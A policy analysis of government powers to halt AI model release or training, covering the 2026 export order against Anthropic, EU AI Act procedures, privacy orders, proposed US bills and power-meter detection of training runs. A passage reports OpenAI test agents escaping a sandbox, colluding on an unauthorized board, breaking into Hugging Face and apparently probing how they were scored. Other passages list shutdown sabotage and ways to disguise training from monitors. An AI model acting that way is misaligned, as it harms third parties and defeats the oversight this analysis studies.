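Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a single company that it now needs an export licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has sent such letters fairly often to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. BIS can send them without the public consultation that a new regulation would normally need.

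Lutnick relied on two powers. The regulation 15 CFR 744.22 lets BIS require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia or certain other countries. The statute 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the statutory power before.

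The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the firm called it "without precedent" for the order to cover every foreign national in the world when the regulation names particular countries.

There is also serious doubt that using a model remotely is an export. A customer in Toronto sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on computers the developer controls. BIS said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked that power.

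The government's best answer may be distillation, which means training one model on another's replies to huge numbers of questions. Remote users can copy some of a model's abilities this way without seeing its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough, because the deemed export rule leaves out object code (the form of a program that computers run) even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

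Export law fits the weights themselves much better, as Rozenshtein argued. The legal case for applying the order was therefore probably strongest for foreign employees who worked with the weights and weakest for foreign customers, though the customers were the likelier source of the cyberattacks officials feared.

A court might never have considered the evidence. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export control decisions from the usual federal rules on agency procedure and judicial review, as Justia's *§4821. Administrative procedure* (2024) shows. Those rules let Vanda ask a judge whether the FDA had adequately explained its clinical hold. Someone challenging an export order can still argue that officials exceeded their authority under the statute or violated the Constitution, but has much less scope to argue that they misjudged the danger.

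A customer made the first of these arguments in court. Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23. It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing in part that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Its law firm, Spencer Fane, reported in July 2026 that the company had dropped *Legion Legaltech v. United States* after access returned. The case ended without a ruling on whether remote access is an export, and BIS could use the same theory again.

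### How the order compares with a hold or a prohibition notice

| | June 2026 order | Clinical hold | Prohibition notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | "Unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence will get the item | Unreasonable and significant risk, or too little information to judge | Risk of serious personal injury |
| Who decides | The commerce secretary | The FDA director whose division reviews the drug | One inspector |
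| What hearing follows | Private negotiations, with little court review | The FDA must answer a complete response in 30 days; a court can review the hold | An employment tribunal decides the facts afresh |
| Who must obey | One company | One trial sponsor | Whoever controls the activity |
| What ends it | The secretary's decision | Satisfying the FDA on the problems in its letter | Fixing the causes listed in the notice |

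The order's biggest shortcoming was how little it explained its reasons. Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to ask Lutnick for the factual basis, the criteria for lifting the order and the name of whoever would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A drug company would expect most of that information in the FDA's hold letter.

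Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on "a phone call." Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that such letters do not need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

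Anthropic had little chance of getting a licence, because BIS reviews applications under 15 CFR 744.22 with a "presumption of denial". Its realistic option was to negotiate with the officials who had stopped it. Some of its concessions concerned future models. A British regulator could not use a stop notice to obtain such promises.

In other respects the order did as well as older stop powers, or better. It took effect on the day officials decided to use it, and Anthropic obeyed in full. According to officials, the company had refused a request to withdraw Fable 5 hours earlier, so it seems to have complied because the order was binding. Anthropic was facing criminal penalties and had recently filed to sell shares to the public. It also controlled access to the models, and any customer could see that they were gone. If a regulator halted a training run, customers could not see whether the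 developer had obeyed.

The stop on Fable 5 also lasted only 19 days, while the FDA holds from 2013 that ended within a year lasted a median of 111 days. But no rule required Lutnick to decide by a particular date, and Anthropic could not have known whether the stop would last weeks or months.

### The case for the government and its critics

The best defence of the order is that officials had no purpose-built power to use. CAISI could test a model but could not restrict one. An executive order Trump signed on June 2 allowed developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, but the scheme was voluntary and not due until August. Officials believed a dangerous flaw was already in public hands. One told Politico that they turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the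 Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* criticized the order's breadth but conceded that, without broader AI safety rules, the Commerce Department may have had no option except one-off private directives.

Even if the danger was not real, the officials may also have been right to act on what they knew on June 12, as the inspector of Chevron's stairs was. That is a reasonable defence of acting that Friday, but it does not explain the secrecy afterwards. Lutnick needed no new law to send Anthropic a written account of the danger the next morning, with a condition for lifting the order.

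Some critics suspected that the government issued the order out of a grudge against Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it in public, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. An administration official told Axios that those models did not reach Mythos's level. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot check which explanation is right. Justice Jackson had the same concern about the Nutrilite seizures. He worried that an official who wants to damage a company can do so before any court hears the case.

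Even opponents of drug-style regulation thought the process compared badly with the FDA's. Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argued in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that an "FDA for AI" would be a mistake but would at least have to give public reasons and allow appeals. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposed that BIS should restrict a model only on a written finding by CAISI, that Congress should see the finding within 48 hours, and that emergency orders should expire after 30 days unless officials produce new evidence. A written finding would have given Anthropic something to answer on the first day, though the expiry rule would have changed nothing in June because Lutnick lifted the order within 30 days.

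### The request that delayed GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and began with about 20 partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026).

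OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but said this was not its preferred way to release models. After technical testing and talks with officials, the company scheduled the general release for July 9, according to DW. A White House official denied giving a "green light", saying OpenAI had never needed one, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

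That was legally correct. But OpenAI received the request about two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models off the market, and it had good reason to think that refusing could lead to a similar letter. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not. The June order had made a White House request much harder to refuse, and a company that complies with a request has no order to appeal.

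## Legal powers to stop AI training or release

Few governments have a law written specifically for stopping AI models. Most such laws and bills take effect when a developer offers a model to outsiders, so a regulator could halt a release more easily than a training run or a company's internal use of a model. The main exceptions are data protection orders, which have stopped companies from training on particular people's data, and a few American proposals to restrict training directly.

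### The EU's power over models on its market

The EU's AI Act contains the broadest stop power now in force. Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this provision since August 2, 2026.

The word "request" suggests that a provider could refuse, as Sarepta at first refused the FDA. But *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

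Article 93 is least specific about when the Commission can use its most drastic measure, taking a model off the market. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a model's risks only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, which is roughly a large-scale threat to the public. To take the model off the market, it needs only to find that doing so is "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect at least as much evidence for a withdrawal, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

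The Commission can collect that evidence itself. *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. Its procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, allow it to demand access to the weights and everything else the provider's employees can see. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would show what the testers were doing. The FDA had no comparable powers in Jesse Gelsinger's trial. But Christoph describes the Commission's unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and the Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues".

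Fining a provider takes time because the Commission must first send it preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and, if asked, give it access to the case file. A provider willing to risk the fine could keep its model on sale during this process.

The July rules also let the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it must find an apparent infringement of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The rules took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

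An interim measure, like a British stop notice under the 2008 Act, therefore requires both a danger and a breach, while a prohibition notice requires only a danger. The difference may be small for the most capable models, because the AI Act obliges their providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. A dangerous model would often be evidence that its provider had failed to do this.

Article 94, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*, gives providers some protection by applying the hearing rules from a 2019 EU regulation on unsafe products. Authorities must normally give a company at least 10 working days to respond before they act. If the matter is too urgent for that, they may act first, but they must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The US Supreme Court has required much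 the same of American officials.

The interim power could be hard to enforce. Disobeying an interim measure is not among the grounds for a fine in Article 101, so the Commission might have to penalize the underlying infringement or repeat its instruction under Article 93. A provider could also challenge the power's legal basis. The AI Act required the Commission to set out "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for its fining cases, and that wording arguably doesn't cover a power to ban a product.

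### Before release in the EU

It is less certain whether EU law applies to a model before its release. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market or into service. Training before any kind of use is therefore arguably outside the Act, as *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) concludes.

Pistillo treats the Act's coverage of internal use as an open question. The Act covers companies that put an AI system into service "for own use in the Union", but its main provision on general-purpose models mentions only placing them on the market. A company in San Francisco that used an unreleased model solely to write its own code would have a good argument that the Commission could not stop that use. The argument would be weaker if staff in a Dublin office used the model too. Internal use before release could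 last for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

Developers that signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have also agreed to "only proceed with the development" of a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. This commitment covers training, but the developer judges the risks itself, as it does in a voluntary pause.

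Developers must notify the Commission of very large training runs, so it may know about a run in advance but have no clear power to forbid it.

### Orders against training on personal data

Data protection authorities can act earlier because training on personal data is itself a use of that data. Two did so in the summer of 2024.

On June 26 that year, a new privacy policy took effect that let Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, train AI models on Brazilian users' public posts. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, suspended that part of the policy on July 2 and set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day Meta did not comply. It found that Meta had explained the change poorly, made it too difficult for users to object, and put children's data at risk. It judged that people faced an imminent risk of serious, hard-to-repair harm to their rights.

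Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. The agency kept the order in force but gave the company more time to show that it had complied. In mid-July, Meta switched off some of its generative AI features in Brazil. The ANPD lifted the suspension on August 30, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the objection form and leave out the data of people under 18 for now.

The stop took six days to impose and about two months to end, and Meta knew what it had to fix. The daily fine was trivial for a company of its size, so Meta probably obeyed for other reasons, such as the number of Brazilians who use its services. The order was also easy to obey because it covered only Brazilian data, and Meta could continue to train the same models on posts from elsewhere.

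Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises the social network X for the whole EU, because X has its European headquarters in Dublin. X had been using Europeans' public posts since May 7, 2024 to train Grok, an AI chatbot. In early August the regulator asked Ireland's High Court for an urgent order to stop this. Within days, X promised the court it would suspend its use of posts collected between May 7 and August 1.

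On September 4 X made the promise permanent, and the court closed the case without deciding whether the training had been lawful. The regulator opened a formal inquiry into that question in April 2025. The promise did not halt work on Grok itself, and its developer, xAI, released a new version, Grok-2, the week after X first made the promise.

European data protection regulators may be able to order a developer to delete a model, which is a stronger remedy than a halt because it would leave no checkpoint to resume from. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued an opinion that they could do this in some cases where a model was trained on unlawfully used data.

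These powers protect privacy, so they depend on whose data went into a model and little on its capabilities. A regulator worried that a model could help someone build a weapon could use these powers only if the developer had mishandled personal data. Even then, the developer might be able to comply by removing the data and training an equally dangerous model.

### American states can demand reports but not a halt

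California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models, but none gives an official the power to order a developer to stop training or releasing one. All three laws require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York's case. Illinois also requires outside audits.

In 2024 California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, including by stopping training. The governor vetoed it. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan has a similar provision, partly because of opposition from AI companies and others.

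California's law requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models, which the EU's law does not clearly cover. California could therefore learn of a danger at a stage when the Commission might have no authority. But to halt the work, the state would have to rely on another law and persuade a judge.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had made both models less likely to refuse such tasks. The test was supposed to run in an isolated environment, but the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing*.

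Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt later spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, and that about 700 of them joined the attack over several days. OpenAI had said that the models were trying to get the test's answers, but the investigators thought the models were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

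Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state filed the lawsuit about four months after the attack, and a judge would have to order any resulting halt.

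### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, two members of the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill that would create a federal stop power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9917, would let the secretary of homeland security issue an order to an AI company after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A text of the bill dated July 13 allows this once the secretary determines that one of the following has happened:

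- The AI system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator had not intended, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission.

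Only the second of these requires harm, so the secretary could act on an early warning, such as a model tampering with its monitoring. But an incident must already have occurred. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, one supporter says the bill empowers the government to act on a "credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill does use the words "credible risk", but in a passage about the controls companies should build, not the one about government orders.

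The sponsors also cite the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic as a problem the bill would solve. The bill probably would not have applied, because a jailbreak that researchers had found but no attacker had used does not fit any of the four categories.

Any order the secretary issues must be proportionate to the incident. The bill lists four possible actions: stopping inference (running a model to produce answers), cutting off users, suspending a particular account or pattern of use, and shutting the system down. For example, if a model caused problems only when customers connected it to power stations, the secretary could suspend that use without restricting anyone else's access.

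The list does not include stopping a training run. Because an order "may include" the listed actions, a secretary might try to go beyond them, but a developer could argue that Congress deliberately left training out. An order to stop inference might still interrupt reinforcement learning, which requires the model to produce answers to be scored, but it would not interrupt pre-training.

The company would have to preserve the weights, warn users and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would then have to verify compliance through an audit, automatic records or an inspection. HSE has no comparable duty to check on a factory after serving a prohibition notice.

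The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider the order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order within 60 days.

After notice and a hearing, the secretary could fine a company that disobeyed up to $20 million a day. That should deter a developer that stood to gain $2 million a day, because the requirement to verify compliance should raise the chance of detection above 10%.

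The bill's most serious omission is that it sets no expiry date for an order and does not require the secretary to state a condition for lifting it. A company that repaired its model after three weeks would have missed the 48-hour deadline for reconsideration and, unlike a drug company under a clinical hold, would have no right to a later decision.

The bill applies to companies that offer an AI system to third parties and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The bill would not cover a developer that kept all its models to itself, however dangerous the models were.

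The revenue test is also badly worded for new models. If "such technology" means the particular system that caused the incident, a model released in June would have earned nothing the year before, and no order could apply to its developer. Congress presumably meant a company's AI business as a whole, and the bill lets the secretary revise the definition by regulation. But a court might have to settle what the phrase means during an emergency.

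### Would the bill have reached the break-in?

The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The purpose is sensible, because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests and would test less if each failure could bring a shutdown order. But the exclusion could also cover the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which they carried out while taking a test.

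OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of structured testing, a term the bill does not define. The government would have the stronger argument, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers. On that reading, the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped. Congress could remove the doubt by excluding only incidents that stay inside the test environment.

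Even if the bill applied, an order might have come too late. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and the agents' attack lasted only days. An order could have required OpenAI to stop running the two models under test, but it is unclear whether it could also have stopped the reinforcement learning that OpenAI chose to pause afterwards.

### Proposals from the developers

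The leading developers have also proposed federal laws, but they disagree about whether the government should be able to block a model. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require a government evaluation before each major release, but the evaluators could not stop the release. If they missed a deadline, the developer could release the model. This resembles the FDA's 30-day rule for new drug trials, except that the FDA can put a trial on hold.

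Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, does include a blocking power, backed by penalties tied to the developer's global revenue. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. The spending test would cover a well-funded company that had not yet sold anything, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would not.

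In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that safety advocates thought the bill was too weak. The court requirement is close to OSHA's system, in which only a judge can stop the work.

Much would depend on how judges interpreted "imminent". The test from mining cases compares the time until harm with the time needed for repair. Under that test, a model with a dangerous tendency that nobody knew how to fix could qualify even if disaster was months away. A judge who took the word to mean "immediate" would rule out nearly everything except an attack in progress. On either reading, the government would find it hard to make its case before a training run.

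Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in a November essay. His principles for legislation include a government power to block risky training. He calls them an "early outline", so whoever drafted the bill would have to choose what triggers a block, who decides on it and how it can be appealed.

Another of his principles is a legal speed limit, under which a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that Anthropic's own voluntary wait is only 14 days. A waiting period covers internal use, which the EU's powers and the AI Kill Switch Act mostly do not. It also requires no proof that a particular model is dangerous, and it ends automatically. Like the FDA's 30 days, it would be most useful if someone examined the evidence during the wait and could extend it.

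### Other bills in Congress

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require developers to publish safety information, report incidents and submit to independent audits. CAISI, the government's model-testing centre, could write rules for the auditors and penalize developers that failed to hire one. But Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, finds it unclear what would happen if an auditor reported that a developer's safeguards were inadequate.

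The draft would also override, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It defines development to include training and deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. This provision would probably prevent a state from giving its officials the power to halt a training run, and the draft contains no clear federal power to take its place.

Amodei, by contrast, argues that federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

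The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would restrict training most directly. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both AI that far surpasses people and systems with certain "precursor" traits. As a moratorium, it would not require officials to find that a particular training run was dangerous, and it would not let a developer restart by fixing a fault. The magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists. In November Casar named a narrower goal for the next Congress, a ban on AI that builds better AI.

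### The main powers compared

The table compares the EU's two powers, the two data protection cases and the AI Kill Switch Act, which is still a bill.

| | EU withdrawal request | EU interim measure | Brazil's order to Meta | Irish action against X | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Necessary and appropriate" | Apparent infringement and urgent risk of serious damage | Imminent risk of serious harm to data rights | Urgent need to protect data rights | One of four kinds of incident has occurred |
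| Decider | European Commission | European Commission | The ANPD | High Court, at the regulator's request | Secretary of homeland security |
| Stage reached | Release; internal use uncertain | Release; internal use uncertain | Training on Brazilian users' data | Training on European users' posts | Use of a model; training not listed |
| Hearing | Normally beforehand, with 10 working days to respond | Afterwards if urgent | Request for reconsideration afterwards | In court, but X gave way first | Petition within 48 hours, answer within five days |
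| Appeal | EU courts | EU courts | Brazilian courts | Higher Irish courts | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None listed for disobeying the measure itself | 50,000 reais a day | Contempt of court for breaking the promise | Up to $20 million a day |
| Exit | Commission's decision, or binding commitments | No expiry date | Compliance plan, after about two months | Permanent promise to the court | None stated |

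## What stopping a training run involves in practice

Obeying an order to halt a training run would be technically easy, because hardware failures already make developers stop and restart large runs every few hours. It is harder to decide what the order should cover and to check that the developer has obeyed it.

### From the order to the restart

Suppose an order arrives five weeks into an eight-week pre-training run on 100,000 chips. In each training step, which takes about a second, the chips together process a batch of data, exchange their results and update the weights. To stop the run, the engineers let the current step finish, save a checkpoint and end the job. If they cut the power without saving, they would lose only the work done since the last checkpoint.

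The chips then sit idle or are used for other work, such as running models for customers. When the stop ends, the engineers load the checkpoint and the run continues from the next step. The file does not decay, whether the stop lasts three days or three months. Reinforcement learning may lose a little more progress, because a model partway through a long task might have to start it again. Stops can disrupt drug trials more, as the unfilled high-dose group in the spinal muscular atrophy trial showed.

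The developer does lose time, and the run may lose some of its value as training methods improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a rival starting a new run after a 90-day halt would need about 24% less computation than one starting when the halt began. After an 18-day halt, it would need about 5% less. The halted developer could use some of the same improvements when it resumed, but could not apply them to the five weeks of training it had already done.

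### What idle chips cost

If a stop leaves *N* chips idle for *D* days, and each chip rents for *p* dollars an hour, the cost is:

*N* × *p* × 24 × *D* × (1 − *u*)

Here *u* is the share of the chips' rental value that the developer recovers by giving them other work.

The B200, an advanced Nvidia chip, rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The older H100 cost $2.74 an hour in October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The 100,000-chip figure is an assumption, but it is within the usual range for large runs.

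| Length of stop | 100,000 B200s, all idle | 100,000 B200s, other work recovers 80% | 100,000 H100s, all idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $69 million | $14 million | $20 million |
| 18 days | $411 million | $82 million | $118 million |
| 90 days | $2.06 billion | $411 million | $592 million |

One 1970 proposal would have let OSHA inspectors order shutdowns of up to three days. The June controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and the US Supreme Court accepted a 90-day wait for the suspended banker.

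These figures are rough. Rental prices include the owner's profit, so a developer that owns its chips probably loses less. But the table leaves out sales lost because the developer's next product is late, and those sales could be worth more than the chips' time.

At the B200 price, a full stop costs about $23 million a day, more than the $20 million daily maximum fine in the AI Kill Switch Act. If a similar fine applied to training, a developer might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to obey, even if certain to be caught. If other work recovered 80% of the chips' value, obeying would cost less than $5 million a day, and the fine would deter violations as long as the chance of detection was above about 23%.

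When a training run is stopped, its chips can run finished models for customers instead, but an authority that cannot tell this from training may insist on switching everything off. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, if inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to power them down, and inspectors or other approved checks would have to confirm that they stayed off. In the 18-day example, the developer would save $329 million if the authority could tell training from other work.

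### What the order has to cover

A developer that had to stop pre-training in week five could start post-training the checkpoint the same afternoon and might end up with a useful product. A stop order therefore needs to define training broadly. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, define a training run as any computation that optimizes an AI's parameters, such as its weights. Their definition expressly includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, with a lower limit of 10²³ for post-training.

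The draft's definition of a training run does not mention distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. Training the second model would count as a run, but a small one could fall below 10²² calculations, the level at which the draft requires a developer to report a run. A stop order that named only the original checkpoint would miss the second model whatever its size, so the order should also cover any model trained on the checkpoint's answers.

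The order also has to specify whether staff may use the checkpoint. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) treat limiting training, post-training and running a model as three separate capacities that a government might need. They argue that once a developer has trained a dangerous model, controls on training matter less and governments have to focus on the model's use.

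A ban on internal use may also slow AI development more than a halt to one run. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to compare two of Anthropic's voluntary measures. In the model, a six-week delay to one pre-training run pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the company's other research continued. Keeping each new model out of AI research for its first 14 days, throughout the period of fastest progress, pushed back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

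Both estimates depend on uncertain assumptions, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. But the reason they differ is convincing. Researchers can spend six weeks improving their methods while one run waits. An order meant to slow the whole company would have to restrict that research too, while an order meant to contain one dangerous model could leave it alone.

Internal use is hard to define, however. Anthropic's 14-day rule, as quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, covers only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Under that wording, staff could use a new model to build products for customers. It is less clear whether they could use it to speed up data centre software that a later training run would depend on. Anthropic can settle such questions itself while the rule is voluntary,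 but a binding order would need to specify which uses it covers.

The stop order also needs rules for copies of the checkpoint. Otherwise, the developer could send the checkpoint to a foreign subsidiary and resume training there. The authority may want a copy as evidence, but each extra copy increases the risk of theft. Scher and colleagues would require developers to provide checkpoints to an international body on request, but would not let inspectors remove storage devices or data from the site.

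An authority could instead record a cryptographic hash of the checkpoint, a short string of characters calculated from the file that would change if even one weight changed. At a later appeal, both sides could use the hash to confirm that they were testing the same model that led to the order. The hash would not show whether someone had kept training a second copy.

### Research on the halted model

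When the FDA stops dosing in a drug trial, doctors can keep following the patients who have already had the drug. In the spinal muscular atrophy trial, patient visits continued during the partial hold. This follow-up is needed to learn whether the suspected harm was real.

The closest equivalent for AI is to keep testing the halted checkpoint. Testers have to run it and may also need to train it a little, to bring out a hidden ability or to see whether a proposed repair works. A ban on all use and training would therefore block the work needed to get the order lifted. American mine law avoids this by letting repair crews stay in a closed area.

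Testing a model can also cause harm, which examining a patient rarely does. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. An order could allow safety research under conditions such as keeping the model off the internet, limiting the computing power used for retraining, and sending the results to the authority. The MIRI draft would let its international body exempt safety evaluations from the limits on training, though it leaves most of the details for later.

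The draft is weaker on how a pause ends. The international body could pause a run after seeing "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and the pause would last until the body considered it safe to continue. A developer would know no more about what to fix than under an order to halt "until the model is safe".

### How an authority would know that a run exists

The simplest source of information about a training run is the developer. Under the MIRI draft, anyone planning a run above 10²² calculations would first have to report it and submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. This is far more than the EU requires, and it would require an agreement between two governments that do not trust each other and have shown little interest in one.

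A regulator that relied only on such reports would be in the FDA's position before Jesse Gelsinger's death. Regulators also need a way to find runs that nobody has reported. For the largest runs, looking for the chips is a good start. Scher and colleagues say that sites with 100,000 H100s or equivalent are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure whether sites with 1,000 could be found, and think that finding fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult.

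The draft would require governments to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² calculations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of that size could therefore fine-tune a stolen checkpoint, but could not realistically finish a large pre-training run.

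Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which keep their own records of use and billing. These records could serve the same purpose as the hour meter on the Pennsylvania quarry's excavator, because they would be hard for the developer to alter. A developer that owned its data centre would have no such outside record.

### How an authority would know that it has stopped

If the order requires the chips to be off, the electricity meter is good evidence of compliance. A cluster of 100,000 modern chips uses roughly 100 megawatts, and a drop of that size is hard to fake. If the order allows the chips to do other work, the authority has to distinguish training from that work.

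During training, chips use more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, so the building's power demand rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter outside the developer's control could detect this pattern in a data centre whose operator claimed to be only running finished models. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method caught at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

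Even a 1% false alarm rate per five-minute interval would produce about three false alarms a day at a data centre that had obeyed the order, because a day has 288 such intervals. Data monitoring committees in drug trials have the same problem when they check results repeatedly. Kimpson and colleagues dealt with it by combining the readings into a running test with a false alarm rate of about 0.1% for the whole monitoring period.

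They also tried eight ways to disguise training. The only one that often worked was to vary enormously how much computation each step used. The strongest version escaped detection in 73% of five-minute periods, but the running test still caught 87% of those runs within a day. In a small experiment, this disguise also increased the computation needed to train a model to the same standard by 93%.

These results come from simulated power data, and nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre of this size. A developer could also install batteries to smooth out the rise and fall in power use, although a second meter between the batteries and the chips would defeat this.

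The method's biggest weakness is that it cannot distinguish a banned run from a permitted one. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on some models and continued other work. A meter might have shown that some training was still going on, but not which model it was for. A meter at one site also could not rule out that the developer had moved the checkpoint to another site.

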